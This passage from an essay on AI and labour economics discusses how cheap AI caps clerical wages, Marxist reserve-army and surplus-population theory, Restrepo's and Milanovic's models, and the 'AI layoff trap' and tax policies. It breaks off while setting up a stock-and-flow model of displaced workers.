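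AI may also make monitoring cheaper. Horning (2023) argues in *‘AI’ and the quest to redefine workers’ autonomy* that much workplace AI is a more responsive form of supervision. He draws on the sociologist Karen Levy's study of American lorry drivers. The government required devices in their cabs to enforce limits on driving hours, and companies added monitors that collected far more data. In the Shapiro-Stiglitz model, closer monitoring lowers pay but increases employment, because workers cost less to employ. Some of the saving may disappear if constant supervision makes the job more unpleasant. If the clerk needed $600 instead of $500 to compensate for her effort, doubling the chance of catching her shirking would lower the wage to $3,540 rather than $3,300.

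The model also fits what has happened to office work so far. Shapiro and Stiglitz expect that when demand for labour falls, firms will immediately hire fewer people but cut wages only as unemployment rises. American payroll records up to June 2026 show much the same pattern, with fewer young people in AI-exposed jobs and almost no change in base pay.

### When the rival is an AI system

An unemployed clerk will not take a job that pays less than her reservation wage, and once hired she stops competing for other jobs. AI has no living costs, and one company's use of it does not stop another from running a second copy the same day, if there is enough compute. Samuelson's objection therefore does not apply to AI, because putting it to work does not use up the available labour.

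Employers compare the price of a machine with the wages it saves, so low pay helped home piecework survive. Marx gives other examples in *Machinery and Modern Industry*. Americans had invented a stone-breaking machine, but the English did not use it because the labourers who broke stones earned so little. For the same reason, women sometimes hauled canal boats in place of horses.

In other trades, no wage cut could have saved the workers' jobs. Marx's example is a steam plough that did in an hour, for 3 pence, as much as 66 men did for 15 shillings. To match it, the men would have had to work for a sixtieth of their pay.

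The same comparison sets a ceiling on what a claims clerk can earn. Suppose she handles 40 cases a day and her salary of $50,000 a year comes to about $200 a day, or $5 a case. If AI can handle the same cases equally well, the most an employer will pay her depends on what AI costs:

| Cost of AI per case, including checking | Most an employer will pay for 40 cases |
|---|---|
| $5.00 | $200 a day |
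| $2.50 | $100 a day |
| $1.50 | $60 a day |
| $0.50 | $20 a day |

At $60 a day she would earn $7.50 an hour, just above the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, and less if the employer must also cover payroll taxes and benefits. At $20 a day she would earn $2.50 an hour, which is illegal for this kind of work and may be less than she can live on. In practice, the company would stop employing people for these cases before her wage fell to $20 a day.

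Her pay may also become uncompetitive well before then. In the earlier example, the clerk needed at least $4,000 a month, or about $190 a day, to make the job worth her effort. Once AI costs less than about $4.75 a case, no wage can both keep her working and compete with it. If unemployment rose to 13.8 per cent, she would accept about $160 a day, but that would only lower the break-even price to $4 a case. If the price of AI is falling quickly, a large rise in unemployment might protect her job for no more than a few months.

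Checking an AI's work can cost more than the compute. Suppose the AI costs $0.50 a case, with $0.10 for compute and $0.40 for a person who earns $200 a day checking 500 cases. Halving the price of compute would save 5 cents a case. If displaced clerks competed for the checking jobs and drove the pay down to $100 a day, the cost would fall by 20 cents, to $0.30 a case. The ceiling on a clerk's pay would then drop from $20 to $12 a day. Unemployed people can therefore lower pay indirectly, by making AI cheaper to supervise.

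The ceiling on wages does not apply to cases that AI cannot handle. If AI can handle 30 of 40 cases but the other ten need an experienced person, the company still has to pay enough to keep someone who can do them. But it needs only a quarter as many experienced workers, so some of those it no longer needs will compete for the remaining jobs.

### Wages in an economy where AI can do all work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies this comparison to a whole economy. He assumes that researchers develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. He also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit. In his model, AI-controlled machines do physical work, and he counts their energy use as part of compute.

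He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand or become infinitely valuable for output to keep rising. His possible examples include producing food and energy, delivering goods and maintaining infrastructure. The economy can grow without expanding supplementary work, which perhaps includes the arts, hospitality, design and customer support. AI may still automate supplementary work, and companies already use it for a good deal of design and customer support.

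Restrepo concludes that AI will eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If farming were done only by people, and their number stayed the same while compute expanded all other production, food would become so scarce relative to other goods that it would become profitable to produce it with compute. People could still farm alongside the machines, but growth would no longer depend on human labour.

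From then on, a worker's wage in this model equals the value of the compute she saves. Suppose replacing a claims clerk takes 10 units of compute a day, and each unit could produce $2 worth of goods elsewhere. Her wage is then $20 a day. If she can also look after old people, and replacing a carer takes 60 units a day, she can earn $120. People earn the most in the job they can do that takes the most compute to automate, so workers with only one skill are at greatest risk.

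Some supplementary work may involve no AI, but its pay is also capped. If carers earned more than the $120 it costs to replace them, employers would switch to AI. According to Restrepo, employers don't automate this work because enough people already do it to keep wages below the cost of automation.

The share of national income that goes to labour tends to zero because compute grows and the workforce does not. Suppose it would take 100 units of compute to replace all the workers in a small economy, and each unit still produces $2 a day:

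| Units of compute | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $400 | $200 | 50% |
| 900 | $2,000 | $200 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $20,000 | $200 | 1% |

Workers are no poorer in the last row than in the first, but almost all the additional income goes to the owners of compute.

Restrepo also argues that total wages will be at least as high as they were before AGI. If 1 per cent of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and worked as they did before, they would produce goods worth their old wages. If that were more than they now contribute to the wider economy, the move would increase total output. But he assumes that competitive markets already organise production as efficiently as possible, so no such gain is possible. Their present wages must therefore be at least as high as their old ones.

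This argument applies to the average wage, and some workers' pay can still fall. Suppose half the workforce are clerks and half are electricians, all on $200 a day. If clerks' pay falls to $20 and electricians' pay rises to $400, the average rises to $210. In the long run, the electricians' pay will also depend on what it costs to replace them with compute.

How suddenly clerks lose pay depends on whether AI is limited by compute or by ability. If compute is scarce, companies automate a task only when doing so becomes cheap enough, and wages change gradually. If compute is plentiful but AI can't yet do a task, companies automate it as soon as AI can. Pay then drops abruptly when AI takes over the last task that kept a group of workers scarce. Such a drop would also send many people into the floating group at once.

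Restrepo's model has no unemployment, since wages adjust until everyone has work, even if those wages are too low to live on. A clerk who can earn $20 a day but needs $80 counts as employed in the model. In reality, she would probably leave the labour market and live on her savings, a partner's income or relief. Restrepo's result that human labour keeps some value is therefore compatible with a large reserve army.

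### How far scarce compute protects wages

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, accept much of Restrepo's reasoning but doubt that workers will gain. Restrepo compares a world with AGI to one with no automated work, but today's workers already use a great deal of automation. Moving from partial to full automation could still lower their pay, as earlier automation did for inventory clerks. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to change how society divides income, so that workers no longer receive the value of what they produce.

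The argument about a zone without AI also depends on labour and compute being the only scarce resources. Suppose 100 people in the zone produce goods worth $20,000 a day and pay $4,000 for electricity, which leaves $160 each. If data centres outside the zone triple the price of electricity, the bill rises to $12,000 and leaves only $80 each. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails in such a case, but replies that AI would help to expand the supply of energy and land, and that wages plus the income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. A clerk who owns no land and rents her home could still be worse off, because that total can rise while her wages fall.

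Scarce compute, unlike scarce electricity, helps workers. A chip that is processing insurance claims can't also be designing drugs, so the insurer has to pay as much for it as other users would. If demand from drug companies tripled the price of compute, the cost of having AI process one of the clerk's cases would rise from $0.50 to $0.70, and the ceiling on her pay would rise from $20 to $28 a day.

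Thompson and colleagues give reasons to expect compute to stay scarce. The performance per dollar of ordinary microprocessors improved by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. The graphics chips that run AI kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of computer vision, which estimated that people would remain cheaper than automation for many visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

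Scarce compute is more likely to delay the fall in a clerk's maximum pay than to prevent it. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as multiplying their training compute by 22,000 would have, whereas more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. The computer-vision estimate is also a poor guide to office work, because it concerns systems that firms must adapt to each task, while a general language model can handle claims, letters and accounts without a separate system for each.

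### AI as a threat in wage talks

An employer can use AI to hold down wages without installing it. Suppose a clerk could earn $100 a day elsewhere, and AI would cost her employer $200 a day for the same work. Any wage between $100 and $200 leaves both better off than if AI replaced her, and if they split the difference she gets $150. If the price of AI falls to $120, the same split gives her $110, which is $40 a day less, although she still does all the work.

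Horning describes AI systems in this role as a "standing reserve army of would-be scabs" (scabs are people who take strikers' jobs). He adds that the systems don't have to work as well as people do, because many companies will accept lower quality if it is cheap enough. His essay is an argument rather than a study of actual pay negotiations. A threat also works only if staff believe it. If the clerk knows that the AI system makes expensive mistakes, she can ignore her employer's threat to replace her.

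Marx called machinery the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes and said one could write a history of the inventions made since 1830 solely for that purpose. He cites James Nasmyth, who invented the steam hammer. After the long engineers' strikes of 1851, Nasmyth introduced automatic machine tools that needed only a boy to watch them. He told a royal commission that he had cut the number of grown men he employed from 1,500 to 750 and considerably increased his profits.

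Marx's main example is the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that automated work that had required a skilled spinner. Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for the factory system whom Marx quotes, said it would "restore order among the industrious classes". It weakened the spinners less than Ure hoped. William Lazonick found in *Industrial Relations and Technical Change* (1979) that men in Lancashire kept running the new mules, supervised their own assistants and built one of the strongest unions in the country. Although the machine could in principle do without skilled spinners, employers still relied on these men to keep the work going.

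AI weakens one of unions' older defences. Marx noted that unions tried to organise employed and unemployed workers together, so that the unemployed would not undercut those with jobs. A union can ask an unemployed clerk not to fill in for strikers, and may offer her money from its strike fund, but it has no similar way to stop an insurer from sending the strikers' cases to an AI system. The strike can still succeed if the system needs people to check its decisions and those people walk out too.

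Unions can also bargain over the use of AI. The Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023. Its new contract barred studios from counting AI output as a writer's work or making writers use AI. These terms protected writers' credits and fees, but they did not oblige studios to commission as many scripts as before. The union also won them when AI still wrote scripts poorly, so the studios' threat to do without writers was weak.

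### Work reserved for people

The cost of AI does not cap pay for work that the law requires a person to do. Since January 2025, for example, California has required a doctor or other licensed clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. But the law does not set a minimum number of clinicians. If a clinician can review 40 cases a day unaided and 200 with AI summaries, the insurer needs only a fifth as many clinicians for the same number of cases.

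Customers may also insist on a human worker. Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of compute could replace an athlete, because spectators value human struggle and achievement. Restrepo is more sceptical about the "human touch" and asks who would still insist on a human therapist if an AI one were as good as the best in the world, available at any hour and never tired. Both can be right, because a patient mainly wants to get better, while a football crowd comes to watch people play.

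A mild preference for human workers raises the limit on their pay but doesn't remove it. If a session with an AI therapist costs $10 and a patient will pay $30 extra for a human one, the human can charge up to $40. With six sessions a day, she can take in up to $240 before expenses. If only one patient in ten will pay extra, there will be work for far fewer therapists.

People displaced by AI can apply for the jobs that remain. Marx thought workers who had lost a specialised trade could find work only in a few inferior trades, which were already overcrowded and underpaid. A licence that takes years to earn keeps most newcomers out of medicine, but a former claims clerk can learn to wait at tables in a week or two. If ten displaced office workers apply for every vacancy, restaurants can keep wages low even if diners prefer human waiters and AI does none of the serving.

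## Whether companies still need displaced people as workers and customers

Companies that no longer need a clerk's work may need her for other work later, and they still want her as a customer. Marx called the surplus population "a condition of existence of the capitalist mode of production", because industry needs spare workers when it suddenly expands.

In office work, AI can now meet much of that need. Suppose a storm brings an insurer 20,000 extra claims in a month. A clerk who settles 40 a day settles about 800 a month, so the insurer would once have needed 25 more clerks. If an AI system settles the claims and one person can check 500 of its decisions a day, the insurer needs two more people and some rented compute. If a quarter of the claims still require an experienced clerk, it also needs six or seven clerks. That is about a third as many extra people as before, and most of them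 must be experienced.

A data centre can switch from one customer's work to another's in minutes, but only if it has spare capacity. Idle chips lose value at their owners' expense, so owners have good reason to keep few of them. An insurer, by contrast, pays nothing to keep an unemployed clerk available, because her savings, her family or the state support her. If many industries expanded at once, compute would become expensive and some companies would hire people again. Office workers could therefore remain a reserve for the busiest periods, though they might wait years for one to come.

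### Reserve or surplus

Marx used "reserve" and "surplus" for the same people, but employers will call on a reserve when business expands and will not call on a surplus. The Argentine social scientist José Nun argued in 1969 that later Marxists had been wrong to treat the two as identical. *The End of Work and the "Marginal Mass" Thesis* (Nun 2000) restates the case and points out that Marx, in his 1857–58 notebooks, the *Grundrisse*, held that every form of society can produce a surplus population. The term "reserve army" describes what the surplus does for industry at one stage of capitalism. Whether surplus people are useful to employers therefore has to be established in each case.

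Nun used the term "marginal mass" for surplus people to the extent that they do nothing for the leading companies, or even threaten them. He was arguing against Marxists who held that even the last landless peasant in Latin America served capitalism in some way. In Marx's England, firms were small and factory workers were easy to replace. By the 1960s, large corporations wanted specialised skills, and multinationals compared countries when deciding where to invest. If a multinational built a car plant in Buenos Aires with machinery designed for a high-wage country, it would need a few hundred trained people, and it wouldn't matter to the company whether 1,000 or 100,000 others nearby were out of work. The government, however, would have to keep the unemployed from threatening the established order. Nun cites apartheid as the most extreme way of doing so.

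The same unemployed people can be a reserve for small firms and a marginal mass for large ones. A displaced claims clerk may be of no further use to insurers but still be someone a hotel or home-care agency wants to hire. She may have a job and still be surplus to the industry she left. The people Nun had in mind mostly lacked the skills large companies wanted. The clerk has those skills, but insurers can get them more cheaply from AI, so more training of the same kind would not make insurers need her again.

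Endnotes' *An Identical Abject Subject*, an essay by a collective of communist writers, explains why the surplus might keep growing. New industries start with labour-saving inventions from older ones, such as the electric motor and the assembly line, so they employ fewer people for their size. Similarly, a company founded today can use AI for its accounts and customer service from the start and never hire the clerks that an older rival is dismissing.

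Endnotes concedes that Marx failed to foresee the industries, such as cars and household appliances, that absorbed huge numbers of workers in the twentieth century, but asks whether he was wrong only about the timing. This defence is weak, because no evidence can refute a prediction without a date. However, manufacturing has since shrunk as an employer in most rich countries, and Endnotes puts services at 44 per cent of world employment, twice industry's share.

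Services can take in displaced people because wages make up most of their cost. Suppose a cleaning firm charges $30 an hour, of which $20 is wages. If displaced people will work for $15, the firm can charge $25 and find more customers. With the same 25 per cent pay cut, a factory that spends $2 on wages for a $30 product could lower its price by only 50 cents. Endnotes therefore expects most surplus people to end up in badly paid service jobs or working for themselves rather than unemployed.

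AI may reduce the number of services that can absorb people in this way. Endnotes defines services as activities that manufactured goods have not replaced in the way the washing machine replaced washing by hand. Translation and bookkeeping were services in this sense until recently. When factory goods became cheaper, sales rose and factories hired more people to operate the machines, but cheaper AI translation can bring in many more orders with hardly any extra translators.

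### Slow growth as the cause

A different explanation for the shortage of good jobs is that the economy grows too slowly. Benanav, in *Automation and the Future of Work 1*, a 2019 essay, agrees with people who fear automation that demand for labour is low, but denies that a leap in technology is responsible. Sublation Magazine traces his account back to Endnotes, though he puts more weight on stagnation. The growth in jobs is roughly the growth in output minus the growth in output per worker:

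| | Output | Output per worker | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | +5% | +3% | +2% |
| Slow growth, technology advancing as before | +1% | +3% | −2% |
| Fast growth, technology advancing faster | +5% | +7% | −2% |

The last two rows show the same job losses with different causes. Benanav thinks the slow-growth row is closer to what happened in manufacturing. Manufacturing's share of employment fell from 22 per cent in 1970 to 8 per cent in 2017 in the United States, and from 30 to 8 per cent in Britain. He expects weak demand for labour to produce underemployment more than mass unemployment, since most people cannot afford to stay out of work for long. In *Automation and the Future of Work 2*, he allows that new technology may be a "secondary cause" if it reaches industries that used to absorb workers, but he still considers the lack of new jobs elsewhere the main problem.

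Moraitis, in *Secular Immiseration*, accepts most of this but objects that stagnation is not an independent cause. He argues that rising productivity itself makes the economy less dynamic, which weakens the industries that might have re-employed displaced workers. If he is right, the slow-growth row describes a later stage of the same process. His argument depends on Marx's theory of value, so an economist who rejects that theory has little reason to accept it.

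Some of Benanav's evidence is out of date. In 2019 he could say that computers did not translate well enough without human help, but translators have since lost many of their orders. His arithmetic still applies, because displaced clerks' prospects depend on growth outside the office as well as on AI. That growth also affects whether they are a reserve or a surplus. A boom would bring many of them back if slow growth is keeping them out of work, but a boom in office work would bring back few if companies can meet the additional demand with AI.

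### Care, building and other human work

The best reason to regard displaced office workers as a reserve is that much other work may still need people. In *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, the economist Branko Milanovic (2026) expects a labour-intensive sector to grow beside the automated one. He lists caring, nursing, sport, fine cooking, bar work and creative writing among the activities that people will do better than AI, or that customers will value more because a person does them. Kosar (2024), in *Marx, Automation and the Future of Work*, finds support for this in Marx, who linked automation with a growing working class. On Kosar's reading, industries with few workers make labour-intensive production necessary in other industries and countries.

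Care work is the most plausible destination for large numbers of displaced workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of home health and personal care aides will grow by 17 per cent between 2024 and 2034. An American home health aide may need as little as 75 hours of training, so a former clerk could start within a month. But median pay was about $35,000 in 2024, and a clerk who used to earn $50,000 will probably look elsewhere first. Construction pays better but takes longer to enter. An electrician's apprenticeship lasts four or five years, so the industry can draw on school-leavers as a reserve but hardly on 55-year-old clerks.

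Demand for care also depends on someone being able to pay for it. Endnotes observes that many service jobs, such as house-cleaning and deliveries, exist only because the workers earn a fraction of what their customers earn. Suppose a clerk on $24 an hour pays a childminder $12 an hour. If the clerk loses her job, she stops paying the childminder and may start competing with her for work. An ageing population will need more care even if clerks lose their jobs, but families and governments will have to pay for it.

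People might also lose their taste for human work. A reader commenting on Milanovic's essay suggests that children who grow up with AI writing and music may never notice what the human version adds. This threatens writers more than nurses, whose patients need someone to lift and wash them.

### Where profit would come from

Marx's theory of profit gives capitalism another reason to need workers. A worker adds more value in a day than she receives in wages, and he called the difference surplus value. Machines and materials pass on only what they cost. If c is constant capital (spending on equipment and materials), v is variable capital (wages) and s is surplus value, the rate of profit is:

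- rate of profit = s ÷ (c + v)

Suppose workers always add surplus value equal to their wages:

| | c | v | s | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary industry | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40% |
| Highly automated industry | 95 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| Fully automated industry | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Milanovic begins by observing that companies adopt AI because they expect higher profits, yet in Marx's theory an economy run entirely on AI would produce no profit, so nobody would invest in it. Each company can still gain by automating before its rivals, because its costs fall below theirs. Once all of them have automated, the advantage disappears and there is less surplus value to share.

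Kosar notes that Marx considered nearly full automation only in the *Grundrisse*, where he wrote that once labour is no longer the main source of wealth, "production based on exchange value breaks down". Kosar reads this as describing a conflict within capitalism, which reduces the labour in each product but still measures wealth by labour. Some recent writers read it instead as a forecast that capitalism will dissolve by itself. Kosar objects that the *Grundrisse* notebooks were preparatory work and that *Capital* assumes a growing working class.

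Milanovic's own solution relies on the human sector. In Marx's theory, investors move their money towards the highest return until all industries earn about the same rate. Prices adjust so that industries with few workers receive part of the surplus value created elsewhere:

| | c | v | Surplus value created | Profit received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated sector | 900 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Human sector | 100 | 500 | 500 | 200 |
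| Whole economy | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Profit is a third of capital in both sectors, although the automated one employs nobody. If the human sector shrank to a fifth of its size, total profit would fall to 100 on a capital of 1,020, a rate of just under 10 per cent. In Milanovic's account, profitable AI therefore depends on a growing human sector. Not all human work would help, because in Marx's theory workers create surplus value only when an employer hires them to make a profit. A nanny creates surplus value if she works for an agency, but not if a family pays her out of its salary.

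### Whether AI could count as labour

Most Marxists classify AI as constant capital, which passes its own cost on to the goods it helps make but adds no new value. If AI created value as workers do, automation would not threaten profit. Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, defends the classification with a thought experiment. In it, a robot costs $100,000 and over its lifetime makes goods that sell for $150,000. Other companies buy the same robot and make more of the goods, and the price falls until a robot's lifetime output sells for only $100,000, which just covers the robot's cost. A company with a monopoly on the robot could keep charging more, but Ross regards its extra profit as a transfer from other companies.

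The same reasoning could apply to people. If workers add more than they cost, companies should compete for them until rising wages eliminate the profit. Ross answers that workers own no means of production and have to accept whatever wages they can get. Marx would add that the reserve army stops wages from rising that far. In his theory, profit therefore depends on surplus workers as well as employed ones.

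Ross was replying to Ian Wright, another Marxist, who attributes profit to human inventiveness. Wright thinks workers can notice ways to get more from the same materials, while today's machines cannot, and he concludes that sufficiently advanced AI will create value too. Ross objects that Marx was explaining a social relationship, not an ability. His example is Einstein, who worked out special relativity in his spare time while working at a patent office. Ross argues that Einstein contributed to profit only by examining patents, however much industry later gained from his physics.

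In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff agree that existing AI is a kind of machinery but ask whether this would still be true if AI became as generally capable as a person. Marx distinguished human labour from the work of bees and spiders partly by people's ability to plan and to turn to different tasks, which a general AI could also have. It would also have to sell its labour as workers do, owning its capacity to work and having nothing else to live on. An AI that met these conditions might count as a worker, and capitalism could then in principle continue without people.

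No AI system is in that position today. The company that runs it collects what customers pay, and the system has no wages to spend. An AI that its owner could buy, copy and switch off would be more like a slave than an employee, and Ross holds that slaves produce no surplus value either. How the AI is classified matters a good deal to Marx's theory, but it hardly matters to the clerk, who loses the same job either way.

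### The mainstream reply

Most economists do not think profit has to come from labour. An investor who pays $100,000 for Ross's robot will want more than $100,000 back over the next five years, because she could have lent the money at interest. At 5 per cent she needs about $23,100 a year, or $115,500 in all. If the goods sold for too little to provide that return, nobody would replace the robots as they wore out, and the price would rise again. In this view the extra $15,500 pays the investor for waiting, and she would receive it even if nobody worked in the factory.

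Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, apply this approach to AI. They describe "artificial labour" as labour-like in production, because it does people's tasks, and capital-like in accumulation, because people can own it and invest in more of it. Its income goes to its owners. Their question is whether automation can finance itself, since companies now also draw on workers' savings, for instance through pension funds. They call the point at which owners' savings are enough "breakaway". Suppose owners save 40 per cent of their income and workers 10 per cent:

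| | Before | After AI takes over more tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' income | 500 | 700 |
| Wages | 500 | 250 |
| Owners' savings | 200 | 280 |
| Workers' savings | 50 | 25 |
| Investment needed to continue automating | 230 | 260 |

Automation at first requires 30 from workers' savings and afterwards requires nothing from them, even though total income has fallen from 1,000 to 950. Edhan and Hellman find that this is possible in general, because a shift of income towards owners can outweigh a fall in output. Companies would then not need displaced people as workers or as savers.

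There is still disagreement about how much of national income capital would receive. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) examines a claim by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel that labour's share will fall to zero. The answer depends partly on how easily machines can replace workers and how quickly equipment wears out.

Evidence from single industries cannot show whether Marx or mainstream economists are right about profit. An oil refinery with few workers earns normal profits, which mainstream economists explain as the return on capital and Marxists explain as value transferred from industries with more workers. The two theories' predictions clearly differ only for an economy in which hardly anybody works, and no such economy exists.

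### The layoff trap

Milanovic points out that mainstream economics has its own version of his puzzle. If nobody earns wages, it is unclear who will buy what the machines produce. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why this danger might not stop companies from dismissing workers who are also their customers.

In a simple example, ten equal firms sell the same product at the same price. Each has one job that AI could take over. The worker costs 100 and the AI system 90, so a firm that automates saves 10. The displaced worker's income falls from 100 to 40, which comes from a new job or benefits. Workers spend half their income on the industry's product, so her spending on it falls from 50 to 20. The industry therefore loses 30 in sales for each worker displaced.

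The firm that dismissed her bears only a tenth of that loss, because the ten firms share the market equally. It saves 10, loses 3 in sales and gains 7. The other nine lose 27 between them, so the ten firms together are 20 worse off. Each firm faces these choices:

| | It keeps its worker | It automates |
|---|---|---|
| The other nine keep their workers | 0 | +7 |
| The other nine automate | −27 | −20 |

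A firm is 7 better off if it automates, whatever the others do. All ten therefore automate, and each ends up 20 worse off than if none had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Foreseeing the result doesn't change a firm's choice, because it still gains by automating. An agreement not to automate would benefit all ten, but each would gain 7 by breaking it.

In general, if s is the saving per job, ℓ the industry's lost sales and N the number of firms, a firm gains s − ℓ/N from automating a job, and all the firms together gain s − ℓ. With three firms in the example, each would bear 10 of the lost sales and gain nothing, while a monopolist would bear all 30. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the problem to be worst in industries with many competitors, contrary to the usual case for competition.

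In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, Ganz (2026) sees Marx's idea of coercive competition here, in which rivalry forces each company to do things that harm companies as a whole. He adds that the loss of customers is closer to a concern of the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who saw that one business's wage costs are income for another's customers.

### What happens to displaced workers' income

The size of the lost sales depends on how much of their old income displaced people recover. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this share η (the Greek letter eta). If w is the old wage and λ the share of income that workers spend on the industry's product, then:

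- ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

In the example λ is a half and w is 100, so ℓ is 50 × (1 − η):

| η | Industry's lost sales | Gain to the firm that automates | Gain to all ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30 | 7 | −20 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 | −10 | 11 | 20 |

When η is above 1, displaced people move to better-paid jobs and spend more than before, so the problem reverses and firms automate too little. The firm that automates receives only a tenth of the additional sales, and its rivals receive the rest. If installing the AI system costs 15, the firm will not install it for a gain of 11, although the industry as a whole would gain 20. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that well-paid work on data centres and power supply could push η up, but they note that displaced workers have usually suffered large, lasting earnings losses.

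The value of η depends on where displaced people go. A clerk who moves from a $50,000 job to one at $38,000 has an η of 0.76. If she joins the floating group instead, η is the share of her old pay that unemployment insurance replaces, and it drops to almost nothing if she has to live on food stamps. As a rough estimate, suppose two-thirds of displaced workers have jobs at 90 per cent of their old pay and the rest have no income. The average η is then 0.6.

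### Policies that would change a firm's decision

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge policies by whether they stop firms from automating more than is good for the industry. Only a tax on each automated job fully prevents this excess. The right tax equals the sales the firm takes from its rivals, which is 27 in the example. The tax row below assumes the government returns the revenue to the industry.

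| Policy | Gain to the firm that automates | Gain to all ten firms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | −20 |
| Basic income for everyone | 7 | −20 |
| 20% tax on profits | 5.6 | −16 |
| Retraining that raises η from 0.4 to 0.6 | 8 | −10 |
| Tax of 27 per automated job | −20 | −20 |

A basic income increases sales by the same amount whether or not a firm automates, so it does not affect that decision. It may make matters worse if higher sales attract new firms, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A payment only to displaced people would help more, because it raises η. A profits tax takes a share of the gain but leaves the firm better off automating. Giving workers a share of profits helps a little, but even if they received all the profits, the lost sales a firm took into account would rise only from 3 to about 5.5, well below the saving of 10.

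Falling wages could end the trap, but at the workers' expense. If pay fell from 100 to 92, a firm would save 2 by automating but lose almost 3 in sales, so it would keep its worker, at a wage close to the cost of the machine.

The tax would be hard to apply to what AI has done so far. American payroll records show companies hiring fewer young people, not dismissing staff on a large scale, and a tax office can't easily count jobs that a company never created. A new firm that used AI from the start would have no displaced workers to pay tax on. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also warn that companies might move their automated work abroad if only one country had the tax. Ganz thinks a tax is too modest for the problem they describe, and wants society to decide how quickly companies automate.

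### Whether other customers could fill the gap

In the example, AI is only slightly cheaper than a worker. If it cost 30 instead of 90, each firm would save 70 per job. After all ten had automated and lost 30 each in sales, each would be 40 better off instead of losing from automation, even though the displaced workers would still have lost 60 per cent of their income. Cheaper AI can therefore make it easier for companies to do without these customers.

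Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a milder form of the problem remains if each further job is harder to automate than the last. If AI costs 30 per cent as much as a worker and η is 0.3, firms in a very competitive industry would automate twice as many jobs as they would if they decided together.

In their basic model, none of the 90 that the firm pays for AI comes back to the industry as sales. In reality, that money becomes income for chip makers, power companies and their staff. If they spent a third of it on the industry's product, they would replace the missing 30 in sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do consider spending by the firms' owners, but conclude that it cannot close the gap when AI saves little. In the ten-firm example, the owners would have to spend three times what they save. If they saved 70, spending 43 per cent of it on the product would be enough.

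However, a company has even less to fear from its own layoffs than an analysis of one industry suggests. A dismissed claims clerk cuts back on restaurant meals and new clothes far more than on insurance. Most of the lost sales therefore fall on companies in other industries, and even a monopoly insurer, which would bear all the lost insurance sales, could ignore them.

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki explained in the 1930s how profits could survive a fall in wages. In a simple economy without government or foreign trade, in which workers spend everything they earn, profits equal investment plus what owners spend on themselves. Another reader raised this point in reply to Milanovic. Suppose AI halves total wages:

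| | Before | Owners spend as before | Owners spend and invest more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, all spent | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Owners' consumption | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Investment | 250 | 250 | 400 |
| Total sales | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Profits | 400 | 400 | 700 |

If owners spend and invest as before, sales and the wage bill both fall by 300, so profits do not change. If they spend and invest more, sales recover completely even though wages do not. Companies as a whole could therefore manage without displaced people's money. But owners don't have to keep spending, and if they cut investment because sales have fallen, profits fall too.

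Marxists argued about this long before AI. Around 1900 the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky claimed that capitalism could keep growing with hardly any workers, as machines made more machines. Luxemburg replied that nobody would go on investing unless someone eventually bought the goods. Spending on AI data centres has so far helped support demand, but the companies building them expect paying customers eventually. Ugalde, in *Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Economics*, sees this investment and spending by the rich as ways to delay a fall in profits, and warns that the investment concentrates growth in one small part of the economy.

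A shift of spending from workers to owners would also change what companies sell and whom they hire. A household living on $50,000 buys groceries and a used car, while an owner with an extra $5 million might buy a house and employ a cook, a tutor and a nurse. Marx made a similar point about domestic servants. Displaced people would still be a reserve, but their chances of work would depend on how many staff the owners of AI wanted.

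## A worked calculation of which categories last

Which group of displaced workers becomes the largest depends on how many people lose their jobs and how they move between the groups. A stock-and-flow model represents each group as a number of people, a fixed share of whom move on each year. The shares used here are illustrative and do not come from data.

The latent group is the source. It consists of office staff whose jobs AI can do, and employers lay off 100 of them a year until the exposed jobs run out. All 100 start looking for work. In case 1, the people already in the other groups then move as follows:

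| Of people in this group, each year | Regular job | Floating | Stagnant | Pauperism | Pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating | 60% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 0 |
| Stagnant | 20% | 10% | 60% | 10% | 0 |
| Pauperism | 0 | 5% | 0 | 90% | 5% |

Anyone who finds a regular job or reaches pension age leaves the reserve army. If L, F, S and P are this year's numbers in the latent, floating and stagnant groups and in pauperism, next year's numbers are:

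- latent = L − 100
- floating = 100 + 0.15F + 0.10S + 0.05P
- stagnant = 0.15F + 0.60S
- pauperism = 0.10F + 0.10S + 0.90P

The first layoffs put 100 people in the floating group. A year later it has 115 members (100 new ones and 15 who are still looking), while 15 people are in the stagnant group and 10 are paupers. The numbers keep rising until as many people leave each group as enter it. At that point, called the steady state:

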